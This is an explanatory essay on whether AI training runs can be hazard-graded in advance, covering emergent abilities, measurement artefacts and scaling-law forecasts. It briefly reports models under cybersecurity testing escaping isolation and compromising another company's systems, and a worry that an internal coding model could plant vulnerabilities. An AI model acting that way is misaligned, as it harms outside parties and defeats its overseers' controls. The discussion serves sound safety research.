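# Grading the hazard of AI training runs in advance when capabilities emerge unpredictably

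## What it means to grade a training run before it starts

Every large AI model comes from a training run, a long computation that can take months. Some laboratories and policymakers want developers to assign each large run a hazard grade before it starts. The grade would determine how closely the developer guards the run, how far it isolates the model from other systems, and who has to agree before work goes ahead.

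The idea comes from older industries. The US Department of Energy puts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US policy proposal that circulated in November 2026, models a common AI hazard scale on both. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own required safeguards.

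The analogy is imperfect because a model does not exist when its training run begins. An inspector can measure the plutonium in a building, and a laboratory director knows which virus is in the freezer, but an AI developer can only estimate what the model will be able to do. This leads to the objection that advance grading cannot work, because a grade given on the first day is a guess if dangerous abilities appear at scales nobody can predict.

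### The stages of a run

A language model begins as a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start at random values. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program feeds the function a very large body of text, compares its prediction of each next piece of text with the actual one, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Nobody enters grammar rules or facts by hand. An explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, states that engineers specify the learning procedure, and that what the finished model can do is "discovered, not designed".

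Developers follow pretraining with two quantities. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a run uses. Better algorithms and data get more out of each operation, so comparisons between years use effective compute, which adjusts for those improvements. Pretraining loss is the average error in predicting the next piece of text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the piece that really came at position i, then over N pieces

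L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

and lower is better. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a loss of log 4, about 1.39. At a probability of one half the loss drops to about 0.69. Loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters, as CSET recounts, while performance on particular tasks is choppier. Much of the quarrel about forecasting concerns the gap between those two facts.

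The reinforcement learning (RL) stage follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, often with tools like a command line, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it answers, though more compute in pretraining still helps.

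Throughout the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. Engineers can test a checkpoint or go back to it if something breaks, but a thief can also copy it.

A grade given before pretraining covers a plan whose later stages are only partly decided. By the first day, the developer has settled the model's size and architecture, the chips it will use, most of the pretraining text and a compute budget. Changing the size halfway largely means starting again. The RL stage is far less settled. Its tasks, rewards, tools and length can stay undecided for months, and so can the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Plans can also change, as when OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned RL run on hold while smaller-scale training and tests went ahead, according to Help Net Security's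 *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

### Hazard, risk and what the grade fixes

A hazard is something that could do harm. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer to define risk as the probability and severity of harm to people, following ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards. The broader standard ISO 31000 counts any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects, which is less useful for deciding how to guard a model. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* makes a related distinction between "AI hazards", which are potential dangers, and "AI incidents", which are harms that have happened.

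If a model can plan and carry out a break-in to a company network, the hazard is the same on a machine with no outside connection as on the open internet, but the risk is much smaller on the unconnected machine.

Proposals differ over whether to grade expected harm or hazard. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, defines tiers by expected harm. In its illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. To place a planned model on such a scale, a developer has to forecast its abilities, what attackers would do with them and how often the defences would fail. Grading by hazard requires fewer estimates. Under a simple rule in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a model is treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming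 that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not intend. A developer applying this rule doesn't have to estimate the odds of misuse, but still needs to know the model's abilities, which nobody can observe before the run starts.

A run's grade affects how it is secured, isolated, staffed and approved. Caputo and colleagues want the weights secured as soon as development of a covered model begins. Shevlane and colleagues suggest isolating the model on machines that no other customer shares and tightly controlling its access to networks and tools. They also propose AI-assisted monitoring of what the model does and a rule that two people must authorise any change to the infrastructure. Both measures need staff, as does a team able to cut the model off quickly. Shevlane and colleagues add that, in a mature system, an outside auditor or regulator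 might have to agree before a risky run proceeds. The 2026 US proposal goes further and would station federal examiners inside the companies while they build their models.

Company policies already do some of this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared three early policies and found that each required stronger protection of model weights as capabilities became more worrying, and set conditions for halting development if safeguards fell short.

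Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra compute. A grade that is too high therefore wastes money and time, while one that is too low leaves a dangerous model under weak controls. The second mistake is harder to undo, because a developer can add or drop monitoring during a run but cannot take back a checkpoint that somebody copied in the first month.

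### Four routes to harm

A model in pretraining only predicts text and has no tools. Once the developer gives it tools, during the RL stage or while testing a checkpoint, the model itself can do damage before it is released. In October 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that models under internal cybersecurity testing had got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised another company's systems.

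Theft is a separate route to harm, and it requires no action by the model. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a thief can take the weights, which are a file, before deployment, and that running a trained model costs far less than producing one, so many more people could misuse a stolen model than could have built it.

Use inside the company comes next, often well before any public launch. Shevlane and colleagues worried that a model used as a coding assistant by the developer's own researchers could insert subtle vulnerabilities into the code, and they suggested testing for that ability before internal use. The last and most familiar route is public release, which exposes the model to many users, some of them malicious. Users will also find ways to get more out of the model than the developer did.

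A single grade may fit some of these routes and miss others. A model that knows a lot about virology but is very bad at operating a computer needs strict protection against theft and careful terms of release, but relatively little isolation during training. A model that is skilled at hacking and practises with live tools needs isolation first. Safeguards don't carry over from route to route either. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests helps with ordinary users but not with a thief, who can train the refusals away. Anthropic tests versions of its models without the safety training for that reason, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a summary of company policies posted on the forum LessWrong.

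Some schemes keep the routes separate. The Future of Life Institute (2023), an advocacy group, drew up a grading table from Anthropic's early classification, with separate requirements for training and deployment. At the table's second level, training required only registration with a national authority, while deployment required safety audits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. But the risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models the company has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones. A model could fully satisfy that process and still have been dangerous in the months before release.

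### The objection

Set out as an argument, the case against advance grading has four premises.

1. An advance grade is only as good as the forecast of what the run will produce.
2. Some dangerous capabilities appear abruptly with scale.
3. Nobody can forecast abrupt capabilities from smaller models.
4. Harm can occur before anyone notices the surprise.

Therefore advance grading fails.

Real schemes depend on forecasts. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic's policy requires certain safeguards to be in place before the company trains a model that crosses a given capability threshold, and staff informally predict whether a model will cross one before the next round of tests. If they wrongly predict that it won't, the safeguards will be late. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the hidden assumptions behind AI testing, says a forecaster must track every input that will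 differ between today's models and the planned one, and must know accurately how those inputs produce capabilities. Missing a single new training method would be enough to make the forecast wrong.

Caputo and colleagues accept the dependence with little concern. They think compute, data and architecture allow reasonable predictions for most high-risk models even before pretraining, so they would assign a preliminary tier on that basis and check it at later stages. They make exceptions for models specialised in fields like biology and for newer reasoning methods, which make the limit of a model's capabilities harder to predict. Much recent progress comes from work after pretraining, so the second exception may now cover most of the runs anyone would want to grade.

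The argument depends on distinguishing abrupt capability gains from unpredictable ones. A test score can jump while a finer measurement of the same ability climbs steadily, and a forecaster tracking that measurement could have predicted the jump. An ability can also improve gradually and still surprise everyone because the developer changed the training recipe between models, so showing that a capability grew smoothly does not show that anyone could have predicted it.

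The claim about harm matters more than it first seems to, because without it a wrong grade would only be an inconvenience. The developer would find the surprise in testing, raise the grade and carry on. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes how such testing can fail. Testers watch for precursors, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. But the dangerous ability may follow its precursor before the next test, or arrive with no precursor at all. In the paper's view, this matters most for misalignment, where a test after training may come too late, while for misuse a thorough enough evaluation could still catch a sudden ability. The point about misuse is reasonable for release decisions, but it assumes that the developer still controls the weights when the test takes place.

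The conclusion also goes further than the premises support. Even if all four are true, they show only that a grade based on a forecast will sometimes be too low, which could lead to harm. Developers may still do better with a grade than without one, and some grades could be based on something other than a forecast of the most likely outcome.

### Where the argument comes from

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research institutes, observed that general-purpose AI systems had tended to show "new and hard-to-forecast capabilities", some of them harmful and unintended. They wanted developers to study weaker models before a large run, forecast the results and write a training risk assessment. They listed emergence, the appearance of an ability only at greater scale, among the limits of their plan because it makes such analysis "much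 harder". That falls short of saying that a run can't be graded in advance, and they kept the recommendation. They added that a developer without confidence in the planned scale could train a smaller model.

Anderljung and colleagues, writing about regulation, called the difficulty the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem". They wrote that overall performance had tended to improve smoothly, but specific abilities sometimes improved quite suddenly, and the range of possible tasks was too wide to test completely. A rule that covers development has to specify which planned models it applies to before they exist, and their appendix concedes that there was then "no rigorous method" for reliably telling which of those would be dangerous. They considered using a compute threshold. They also considered exempting any model likely to be weaker than one already shown to be safe, but noted that a smaller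 model with a better algorithm or better data might outperform the safe one, and that an outsider could hardly tell.

Although that comes close to the full objection, the same paper advises developers to predict a model's capabilities before training, partly by experimenting on small versions of it. If the predictions are worrying, it recommends more frequent tests or security milestones that must be met first. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 94% agreed that leading laboratories should assess risk before training.

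Both papers were written when the danger still lay mostly in the future. Anderljung and colleagues judged that no broadly capable model yet appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI stopped its RL training in August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that its coming Astra model might meet the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. It conceded that "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Here too, a developer accepted much of the worry about surprise and treated it as a reason for more documentation in advance.

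The next section covers experiments that test whether capabilities really do appear abruptly. The record of forecasts from smaller models then tests the claim that nobody can see such jumps coming, and pretraining loss is the obvious candidate for a single number that could stand in for a forecast. The RL stage matters both for forecasting and for whether harm can arrive before anyone notices. Grading by the worst plausible outcome challenges the opening premise, that a grade needs a good forecast. Hold points, which are planned stops for testing, bear on the premise about unnoticed harm. Re-planning during the run bears on the inference that grading fails altogether if the first grade is mistaken.

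## What counts as an emergent capability, and how much is due to measurement

The claim that some dangerous capabilities appear abruptly with scale comes from research on "emergent" abilities, but researchers use that word in several ways. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some papers use it to mean a sudden improvement as models get bigger, while others use it for any ability that nobody explicitly trained the model to have. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) records another definition, which combines sharpness and unpredictability. A capability can have one of these properties without the others, and a person grading a training run needs to know which are present.

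### Four meanings of the word

An ability can appear suddenly, with no intermediate stage, and still be predictable. Suppose a developer gives a model a calculator, and the model's success rate at multiplying ten-digit numbers jumps from almost zero to almost perfect that afternoon. The jump surprises nobody, because people know what a calculator does and the test for multiplication already existed.

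A steep rise in measured capability can be continuous. If a task requires fifty correct steps in a row, a model fails nearly every time until it is very reliable at each step, and then its success rate rises quickly with a little further improvement. An engineer who had measured the model's reliability on individual steps could have predicted the rise.

Some capabilities improve gradually and still surprise people. An exam score might stay at the level of guessing across several model sizes, then rise a few points with each larger size. Anyone who extrapolated from the flat scores would have been wrong, even with results from every model.

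Sometimes a capability that seems new was already in the model before anyone looked for it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had adapted OpenAI's GPT-3 language model for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that got the game to discuss any subject they liked, which in effect gave them full access to GPT-3.

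Only some kinds of emergence make a grading scheme less accurate. A developer who expects a jump in capability can raise the grade before it happens. But if nobody tests for an ability, the grade will be too low even if the ability grew smoothly.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats emergence as relative to a particular sequence of models and a particular measurement. On that view, anyone who calls hacking an emergent ability also needs to say which models and which test they mean.

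### The evidence from 2022

In early 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that loss falls smoothly while some skills appear suddenly. Their best-known example is GPT-3's arithmetic. No version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right even 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%.

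Ganguli and colleagues gave two more examples. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% on it at sizes below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. Google's program-writing models improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when their size roughly doubled. Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting overall performance and specific skills to predicting weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a given day. They chose harmless skills as examples but warned that harmful ones might also appear at scale and be hard to anticipate.

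A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the definition that most later work uses, which is that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near random up to some scale, then rises well above random. They collected cases from several model families and gave the training compute at which each ability appeared. GPT-3 acquired three-digit addition and subtraction at about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, but four and five digits took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, some thirteen times as much. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), puts the full list at 137 abilities.

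In one of their cases, experts looked directly at a test and misjudged what a model would need to beat chance on it. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective. They proposed building a model of comparable size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM then beat chance at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without that change, so more scale was enough.

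Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in techniques. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps before answering did not beat ordinary prompting until training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP. This makes it harder to learn about large models by testing small ones, because a method of drawing out ability can look useless in a small model and still work in a large one.

Wei and colleagues say that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed and that better data can lower it, so their list of emergent abilities would not give a regulator fixed danger thresholds. In their own examples, Gopher did well on MMLU with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model trained with a similar amount of compute, did so with 70 billion.

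The definition also moves too quickly from an ability being absent in smaller models to its being unpredictable. Its absence implies only that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the same score. Wei and colleagues had some evidence that other measurements might do better. On six emergent tasks, the model's loss on the correct answer was already improving at sizes where the official scores were still near chance. They cautioned that requiring an exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". But they added that they could not tell from the loss curves at what scale the scores would rise sharply.

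### How steady improvement produces a steep curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned that caution into a full alternative explanation. The arithmetic behind it is short. Suppose a task has L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and success on one step does not affect the others. It gets the first two right with probability p × p, the first three with p × p × p, and the whole task with probability

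P(success) = p^L

For a task of fifty steps this gives:

| Chance of getting one step right | Average number of failed steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% |

All three columns describe the same models. Reliability per step improves by a tenth from the top row to the bottom, while the chance of finishing improves more than a hundredfold. The middle column falls at an even pace.

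To connect this with scale, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss on each token, the unit of text a model predicts at one go, falls as a power of the number of parameters N. Write it as (N/c)^α, with c a constant and α negative. Loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right token, so

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

P(L tokens all right) = exp(−L (N/c)^α)

Both expressions change smoothly with model size. But when L is large, the second stays near zero across a wide range of model sizes and then rises sharply on the usual graph, which has model size on a logarithmic axis. Counting wrong tokens instead gives roughly L(1 − p), which changes gradually.

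GPT-3's addition scores rise less abruptly when measured per digit. If an answer has three digits and the model is equally accurate on each, independently of the others, then 1% accuracy on whole answers means about 22% per digit, 8% means about 43%, and 80% means about 93%. The improvement is still large, but it doesn't start near zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the scoring. As the models grew, accuracy on whole answers jumped for the longer answers, but the number of edits needed to correct an answer fell smoothly. When they added many more test questions, they found that even the small models got some answers completely right. The extra questions mattered because a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of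 scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

The evidence for other model families had to come from published results. On BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a set of cases annotated by hand, more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives full marks if the correct option gets the highest probability and none otherwise, and the other requires the output to match the target exactly.

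The 92% figure is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because widely used metrics will account for many claims of any kind, and the figure does not correct for how often BIG-Bench uses those two. The researchers' next test provides stronger evidence. They took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed emergence under the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score, and the emergence disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. They also made emergence appear in small image networks that improved steadily at reconstructing pictures. The networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff.

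Public accounts of the result went further than the paper. In an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer suggested that the worry about unpredictable emergent capabilities could perhaps be dropped. The paper says it does not claim that large language models cannot display emergent abilities, only that some earlier claims of emergence look like products of the analysis. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and later experiments have mostly supported their view.

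### Changes that survive a smoother measure

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 datasets and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, a set of school mathematics problems and its Chinese translation.

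They therefore redefined emergence in terms of a loss threshold, η. Performance is no better than guessing while the loss is above η, and improves as the loss falls below it. Since larger models reach lower loss, a threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size.

The bend remained when Du and colleagues switched the two exams to continuous measures. The probability the model gave the correct option stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score did improve earlier, but they explain that it can improve without the model knowing more answers. Suppose the right answers to a set of four-option questions are spread evenly. A model that always puts all its confidence on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option a quarter has 0.75. Lower is better, and the second score is half the first, yet neither model knows anything about the questions. Loss on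 the correct answers can also fall without accuracy rising, because the model may find the wrong answers more probable at the same time. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, found that loss on mathematics questions fell by 31% in small, older models while accuracy stayed near 20%.

Du and colleagues found that scores stay flat until the threshold of 2.2, then climb gradually. Extrapolation is unlikely to predict this rise, because the flat stretch gives no indication of the slope that follows. The threshold is also specific to their text and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces), so another developer could not simply reuse the number 2.2.

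Studies of random seeds found something closer to a real jump in capability. A seed is the number that fixes a run's chance elements, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples. Developers usually train one model at each size, so they see only one of the possible outcomes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition problems with up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at every size, then tested them on 40-digit problems. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer sums and those that had not. Results for a single seed could therefore show a sudden breakthrough or a steady improvement as size increased, depending on which group its model fell into at each size.

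The share of runs that succeeded changed gradually. To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, and still found both groups.

The researchers could not afford to pretrain large models dozens of times, so for a more realistic test they took Qwen2.5, a family of open models from China's Alibaba, scrambled the final attention layer and the output layer, and continued training with 80 different seeds. When 10% of the training data consisted of MMLU questions, the half-billion-parameter models split into two groups. Some scored close to zero and the rest scored 25% or better. The low-scoring models had mostly failed to learn the required answer format, so the split mostly reflects a less impressive ability than passing exams. The split also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, and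 a statistical test indicated that a single group was very unlikely. The models' ordinary training loss, however, had a single smooth peak across the seeds.

Zhao and colleagues also found that a few random seeds produce an ability at scales well below those where most seeds do. These first successes are an early warning, but a developer who trains each small model only once will probably miss it. If one small run in ten succeeds, the developer would miss the ability nine times out of ten with a single run, and about a third of the time with ten runs.

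A capability can also appear quickly within a single run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Pythia, a set of open models with saved checkpoints and ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated pattern. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. The moment of learning varied from seed to seed. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between consecutive checkpoints, usually 1,000 training steps apart.

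To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. They did this for the 16 most important attention heads, the components that determine which earlier parts of the text the model draws on at a given point. Most of the missing ability appeared. The earlier checkpoint would have failed the test even though it had nearly everything the task required.

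Each of those tests was a single prompt for a very simple skill, so they aren't evidence that a model could suddenly become capable of hacking or virology within 1,000 steps. A broad ability draws on many small skills. If a model learns them at different times and each contributes a little, the broad ability can improve smoothly, but if a task requires all of them, the model can't do it until it has learned the last one. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves mention a hypothesis of this kind, in which large models succeed because they are more likely to have learned every skill a task requires.

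Other work found both abrupt and gradual changes. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), distinctions that depend on one word appeared within a single interval of 1,000 steps, while those that depend on several words emerged gradually in the same model. The paper does not claim a true discontinuity, because its measurements could not show how the change unfolded within that interval. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of numbers develops smoothly during pretraining. In separate models trained only on three-digit addition with the same method, accuracy on unseen sums jumped quickly with one random seed and never rose above chance with another.

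*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracked grammar with a continuous measure, the log-probability of a correct sentence minus that of an incorrect one. For most grammatical rules, this margin grew over the same period as accuracy, so their improvement was not an artefact of the scoring. Different rules improved at different checkpoints, while the overall training loss fell smoothly. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes models switching abruptly back and forth between modes of behaviour during pretraining, which showed in the probabilities as well as the scores. Results on ten common datasets remained stable, so a developer tracking only those would have missed the switches.

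*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others. That seems right. The measurement objection is convincing for the original arithmetic results, but it gives little support to the general claim that abilities never change quickly.

### Which curve a hazard follows

Another reply to Schaeffer and colleagues fully accepts their arithmetic but holds that a harmful act usually has to work as a whole. An attacker who completes only 45 of the 50 steps of a break-in has not stolen anything. In such cases, the steep curve reflects a real rise in the ability to cause harm, and scoring each step separately gives a smoother graph but measures the damage less directly. Schaeffer and colleagues partly allow for this by conceding that the best metric arguably depends on what people care about.

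However, the formula p^L assumes that steps are independent, which is rarely true of attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't strictly true even for the digits of a sum. If an early success makes later ones more likely, the true chance of finishing is higher than p^L. An agent can also notice a failed step and try again. With one independent retry per step, its effective reliability on each step becomes 1 − (1 − p)². At p = 0.90 that is 0.99, which raises the chance of completing the fifty-step task from 0.5% to 61%. This can happen without any step becoming easier, because the model has got better at spotting its own mistakes or its developer has given it a tool that does so. A grader who tracked only single attempts would miss the change.

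The hazard also depends on whether an attacker can repeat the whole task. If each try has a 0.5% chance of success, 200 independent tries have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attack that is easy to repeat and hard to notice therefore becomes hazardous while the benchmark score is still very low, whereas one that sets off an alarm at the first mistake becomes hazardous later, near the steep part of the curve. When the hazard appears thus depends partly on the target's defences, which benchmarks don't measure.

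### What a smooth measure offers a grader

Dangerous capabilities can appear abruptly when measured by performance on complete tasks. Even a steep but continuous rise can look abrupt, because developers build few models at the largest sizes. GPT-3's addition score, for example, rose from 8% in the version with 13 billion parameters to 80% in the next largest, which had 175 billion. True discontinuities aren't required, and the best evidence for them comes from narrow, harmless skills in small models. Schaeffer and colleagues treat the sparse sampling of large models as a defect in the evidence for emergence. That is a fair criticism of a graph of past results, but a developer about to train the next model faces the same gap and can fill it only by paying to train intermediate sizes.

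A smooth underlying measure still helps a good deal. It can show improvement while the whole-task score is still zero, so a developer who sees reliability per step rise from 0.80 to 0.90 has a reason to raise the hazard grade before a single complete attack succeeds. It also lets the developer calculate the chance of success instead of guessing, but the result is sensitive to small errors. Suppose the forecast for the next model is 0.98 per step on a fifty-step task, which means a 36% chance of finishing. If the true figure is 0.97, the chance is 22%, and if it is 0.99, the chance is 61%. An error of one percentage point, small by the standards of most forecasting, can be the difference between a model that usually fails and one that usually succeeds. Developers also can't count on finding an orderly trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports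 one in only 18 of 46 tasks.

The random-seed results show a further limit on prediction. When some runs acquire an ability and others do not, even a grader who knew the trend perfectly could give only the probability that the planned run will acquire it.

The harder condition to meet is that someone must have chosen the measure in advance. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore GPT-3's arithmetic because everyone already knew that arithmetic was the skill in dispute, and because the answers could be scored digit by digit. Ganguli and colleagues warned that developers may not know most of what a model can do, even after training it. If nobody has thought to test for an ability, graders have no partial progress to measure and no curve to extend, so whether the ability grew smoothly makes no difference to the grade.

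## How accurately capabilities can be forecast from smaller models

Once somebody has chosen a capability to measure, a developer can train a series of small models, look for a trend in their scores and extend it to the size of the planned run. If this works, the objection's third premise, that nobody can forecast abrupt capabilities from smaller models, is false for the capabilities people thought to test. Extrapolation works best for pretraining loss, which many forecasts use as their starting point.

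### The loss law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised the usual formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because the next word can't always be predicted. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B scale these two terms, and α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

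In an invented example, E = 1.7, α = β = 0.3, and limited model size and limited data each add 0.2, for a loss of 2.1. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, making the model ten times as large and training it on ten times as much text halves both terms and lowers the loss to 1.9. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so this step takes a hundred times as much compute. Another hundredfold increase lowers the loss only to 1.8.

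To find the five constants, researchers train many small models with different values of N and D and record each one's final loss. A program then searches for the constants that best fit those results. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of predicted and observed loss, using a penalty that limits the influence of a few odd runs. They started the search from many points because a single search can stop at constants that aren't the best fit. To forecast a large run's loss, researchers put its N and D into the fitted formula. They can also use the formula to estimate the best model size and amount of text for a given amount of compute. For the compute DeepMind used on Gopher, the estimate was 40 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, with more text.

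The formula's constants depend on how the models are trained. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to models that fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. It recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training text as Hoffmann and colleagues did for the same compute. Fitting the formula also requires a varied set of small runs. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) points out that researchers need nearly the lowest achievable loss at many combinations of model size (N) and amount of training text (D), which is harder than finding the lowest loss at each level of compute.

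Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much tuning this requires. They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. At each size they tried many combinations of training settings, such as how far each update moves the weights. With 4 combinations per size, no law was visible. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tunes too little could easily conclude that there is no trend to extrapolate.

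Even a well-tuned law becomes less reliable as it extrapolates further from the data. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, because the estimates of E varied widely. They also compared two model designs, one of which scaled better over the sizes tested. The weaker design was projected to overtake the other eventually if each had its own E, but never if they shared the same E. The small runs gave no way to check which assumption was correct.

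### What OpenAI forecast before GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss on internal company code that was not in its training data. OpenAI fitted a simpler law, L(C) = aC^b + c, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here L is loss, C is compute, b is negative and c is the loss that remains however much compute is used. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results.

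OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's capability on HumanEval, a set of problems that each require writing a short Python function. The pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power of compute, and extended that trend to GPT-4 from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It registered the forecasts before training finished, using only information available before training started. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

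This is impressive, and because the prediction was registered in advance, it is stronger evidence than most later work, which tests forecasting methods on models that already exist. But the method can only extrapolate from pass rates above zero, so OpenAI limited it to problems that every model in the series solved at least once, given enough attempts. That excludes the abilities the objection is about, which small models lack altogether.

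OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on the test as they got larger, so anyone extrapolating from their results would have forecast a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### From loss to a task score

Many forecasters work in two steps. They use a loss law to predict the planned model's loss from its compute, then use a second curve to convert that loss into a task score. A common choice for the second curve is

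score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where b is the score of a model that knows nothing, a is the height of the rise, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k sets the steepness.

Each step has its own errors, and the second can magnify those of the first. Suppose that b is 25%, a is 70 points, L₀ is 2.0 and k is 10. A loss of 2.0 then gives a score of 60%, and a loss of 2.02 gives 56.5%. A 1% error in the loss, which would be a very good forecast, therefore changes the predicted score by 3.5 points, even if the curve itself is exactly right.

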